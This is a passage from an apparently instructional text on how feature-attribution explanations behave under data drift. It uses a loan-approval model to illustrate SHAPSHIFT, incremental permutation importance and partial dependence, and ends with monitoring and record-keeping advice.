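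The method was tested on images with added noise, fog and other damage. The damage was then undone in parts of each image to check whether performance recovered as the scores implied. On pictures of clothing, the correlation between the scores and the recovery was 0.58 to 0.82, depending on the type of damage. For scores based on the difference between old and new Shapley values, the correlation was at most 0.06. A feature's attribution can evidently change a lot even when the feature has little to do with the fall in performance.

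### Attributing a change in predictions

A bank may also want to know why its approval rate has changed. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains a change in a model's average prediction by changes in the sizes of subgroups. For a decision tree, it uses the shares of cases that go each way at every split.

The tree that exactly reproduces the loan model splits on overdraft use, then on income among overdraft users. In the earlier shift, overdraft users rose from 20% to 60% of applicants, and the share of them with a variable income rose from 10% to 30%. The average prediction rose by 0.136, from 0.132 to 0.268. If only overdraft use had changed, the average would have been 0.196. If only the share with a variable income had changed, it would have been 0.156. Averaging over both orders gives

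- overdraft use: [(0.196 − 0.132) + (0.268 − 0.156)] / 2 = 0.088
- variable income among overdraft users: [(0.156 − 0.132) + (0.268 − 0.196)] / 2 = 0.048

For other models, Bewley and colleagues use a surrogate tree and add a term for changes within its leaves. With the one-split tree from launch, overdraft use still accounts for 0.088 of the change. The remaining 0.048 (35%) is unexplained because the tree has no split on income.

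In a random forest that predicted whether breast tumours were malignant, the average prediction fell by 25.3 percentage points between the first month's cases and later ones. The share of this fall left unexplained ranged from 0.4% in the best of the forest's 100 trees to 31.2% in the worst. In the best tree, an increase in cases with normal-looking nucleoli (small structures inside the cell nucleus) accounted for most of the fall. But another tree might explain the same fall with different subgroups, and neither explanation would show whether the new predictions are accurate.

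### Updating explanations on a data stream

The methods so far compare batches of data. A lender could instead update an explanation after every case. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* (2022) adapts permutation importance to data streams. A simple update rule for this purpose is a weighted average of the old score and the latest evidence:

Sₜ = (1 − α) Sₜ₋₁ + α dₜ

Here Sₜ is the feature's importance after case t. To get dₜ, the analyst replaces the feature's value in case t with its value from an earlier case and records how much the loss rises. The constant α determines how fast older cases lose influence. A case from k steps ago has weight α(1 − α)ᵏ, so a larger α gives recent cases more influence.

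For the importance of variable income, dₜ is 0 for most applicants. Among overdraft users whose income value changes, it is +0.6 or −0.6, depending on whether they default. The average at launch is still 0.01296, as before, but the standard deviation is 0.113, almost nine times the average, so the score has to average over many applicants. The table shows the score's standard error and how many outcomes it takes for the score to fall by half if income stops mattering.

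| α | Standard error at launch | Outcomes until half the old score is gone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0080 | 69 |
| 0.001 | 0.0025 | 693 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0008 | 6,931 |

With α = 0.01, the score gives so much weight to recent outcomes that random variation could easily hide an importance of 0.013 or push the score below zero. With α = 0.0001, the score is precise, but a lender that receives 1,000 outcomes a month would need about seven months to see half of the change. The lender also has to wait for the outcomes themselves, whatever the value of α.

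The scores also depend on which past cases supply the replacement values. Uniform sampling gives every past case the same chance of being chosen, while geometric sampling favours recent cases. *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* reports that, with frozen models and no drift, the incremental scores closely match ordinary ones averaged over ten shuffles. Under drift, the choice of sampling substantially affects the scores. For example, the importance of income should be 0.091 after the loan applicants change, but it would be 0.073 if the replacement values still came only from applicants at launch.

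An analyst can update a partial dependence curve in the same way. For every value on the grid, she runs the model on the latest case with the feature set to that value, and averages the prediction into the curve with weight α. This requires no outcomes, and in the loan example it is less noisy than updating the importance score. With α = 0.01, the rise in the income plot has a standard error of 0.017, or 14% of its launch value of 0.12, compared with 62% for the importance score. The lender can therefore discount old cases faster in its plots than in its importance scores. It should also move the grid if the feature's range changes, or the curve will keep including values that no longer occur.

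If the model keeps learning from incoming data, the averages mix predictions from several versions of it, so the lender would need saved copies of the model to interpret a change in the curve.

### Which changes affect which tools

The next table assumes the lender recomputes each result on current data. The model is frozen except in the retraining row. The surrogate column shows whether an approximate surrogate built at launch keeps its fidelity. An exact surrogate keeps its fidelity under every change except retraining.

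| Change | Permutation importance | Partial dependence | Surrogate's fidelity | SHAP values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different applicants | Changes | Changes if features interact | Can change | Change |
| New correlation, same share of each feature | Can change | Same with two features, can change with more | Can change | Can change |
| Same applicants, different risks | Usually changes | Same | Same | Same |
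| Retraining | Can change | Can change | Can change | Can change |
| Random errors in one feature | Usually falls | May stay the same | May stay the same | May stay the same |
| Random errors in outcomes | Shrinks | Same | Same | Same |
| Column filled with one value | Zero for that feature | Can change for other features | Can change | Change |
| Reversed codes | Can turn negative | Can change for other features | Can change | Change |

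Only permutation importance changes when default risks change but the inputs do not, and even it does not change if everyone's risk rises equally. Once outcomes arrive, the lender should check the model's error and compare predicted with actual default rates before looking at importance scores. Until then, it can combine attributions with simple counts of inputs, missing values and predictions. It can estimate the false alarm rate by running the same checks on many random splits of the launch data, where any alarm is false because nothing has changed.

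Someone who had only two charts from different dates could not tell several of these rows apart. Each stored explanation therefore needs the model version, the date and a copy of the reference data, or at least a fixed link to it. For an importance score, the record should also include the loss function and the date up to which outcomes were complete. For Shapley values, it should include whether they are interventional or conditional. If the rise in the income plot grows from 0.12 to 0.36 and both records have the same model version, the lender knows to look for a change in the applicants.

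The lender should recompute its explanations on a regular schedule and after every retraining. It should also test old explanations on current cases before anyone uses them again. It should compare a surrogate's predictions with the model's, overall and for each kind of applicant. The one-split tree from launch would fail this test after the shift in applicants. To test an importance ranking, the lender can replace the top features with typical values and check that predictions change more than when it replaces random features, as Ozechi did with card transactions. To test a dependence plot, it can set the feature to a few values for a sample of recent applicants and compare the average predictions with the stored curve.
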